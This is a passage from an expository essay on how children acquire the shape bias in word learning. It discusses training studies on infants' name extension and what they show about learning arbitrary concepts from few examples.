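All three groups learned the categories they had trained on, but only the first carried a bias over to new words. This is evidence that a finite list of categories can teach more than memorisation. The list had four categories and eight objects, far fewer than any standard benchmark, yet children in the first group learned something from it that they could apply to new words and objects. The number of categories was the same in all three groups, so it can't explain why the other two groups didn't do the same. Children generalised only when the categories had names and followed a common principle.

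The evidence is limited because each group had only eight children and parents supplied the word counts. Parents might also have continued the training at home, but parents in the third group had heard the experimenter naming objects week after week too, and their children's vocabulary growth did not speed up. Smith and colleagues also note that their categories followed shape more strictly than real ones do, which may have made the bias easier to learn.

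A later training study, *Beyond the Shape of Things*, taught infants to extend names by what objects do. By 19 months, they did this with words they had never heard, which shows that infants can learn a bias for function as well as shape. But their vocabularies grew no faster than those of a control group. Unlike the untrained infants in Smith and colleagues' study, those in this one already preferred shape. Shape and function usually lead to the same name for an object such as a spoon, so the two biases may have been equally useful. There is therefore less evidence that learning a bias speeds up everyday vocabulary growth than that infants can learn one from a few categories.

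Observations outside training studies fit the same account. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes a study that followed children over time and found that their attention to shape increased as they learned more nouns. This alone does not show which caused the other, and each may influence the other.

### One kind of distinction and arbitrary concepts

The training was useful at home because shape was the right property for the words the children were about to learn. Most of the first 300 nouns children learn name objects that adults judge to be similar in shape. The children had learned which kind of distinction to expect, and this helped them both in the laboratory test and with everyday words. A network trained on Omniglot is in a similar position when it is given a new alphabet.

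The shape bias doesn't help children learn concepts that don't depend on shape. A child can't use shape to work out which of two similar trays is the chromium one, and in that experiment the teacher's "not the red one" revealed that colour was the relevant property. Even for shape, the usual test is easy. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the objects have very simple shapes and that the correct choice is an exact match, so a child needs to know that shape matters but doesn't have to analyse how an object's parts fit together.

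To learn an arbitrary concept, a child must work out from the examples which property matters. The children who trained on colour and texture categories might have learned to do this, since their training showed that names can depend on different properties, but the test could not have detected it. It gave only one example of each new word, and a child can't tell from a single red, furry cube whether the word refers to its colour, texture or shape. A child who had correctly concluded that any of these was possible would have chosen at random. A fairer test would have given two examples of each word, such as two red objects with different shapes and textures.

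Xu and Tenenbaum gave children several examples of each word, but the word's possible meanings were nested, with Dalmatians inside dogs and dogs inside animals. Children had to decide how broad the word was. This is easier than choosing between cross-cutting properties, and much easier than finding a rule such as "red or square, but not both".

Children can learn more than one bias. Smith and colleagues mention a related study in which young children learned to extend the names of artificial objects with eyes by both shape and texture. The features children use to extend a name can therefore depend on the type of object. But these children learned this through training on such objects, and the eyes were a cue for when to apply it.
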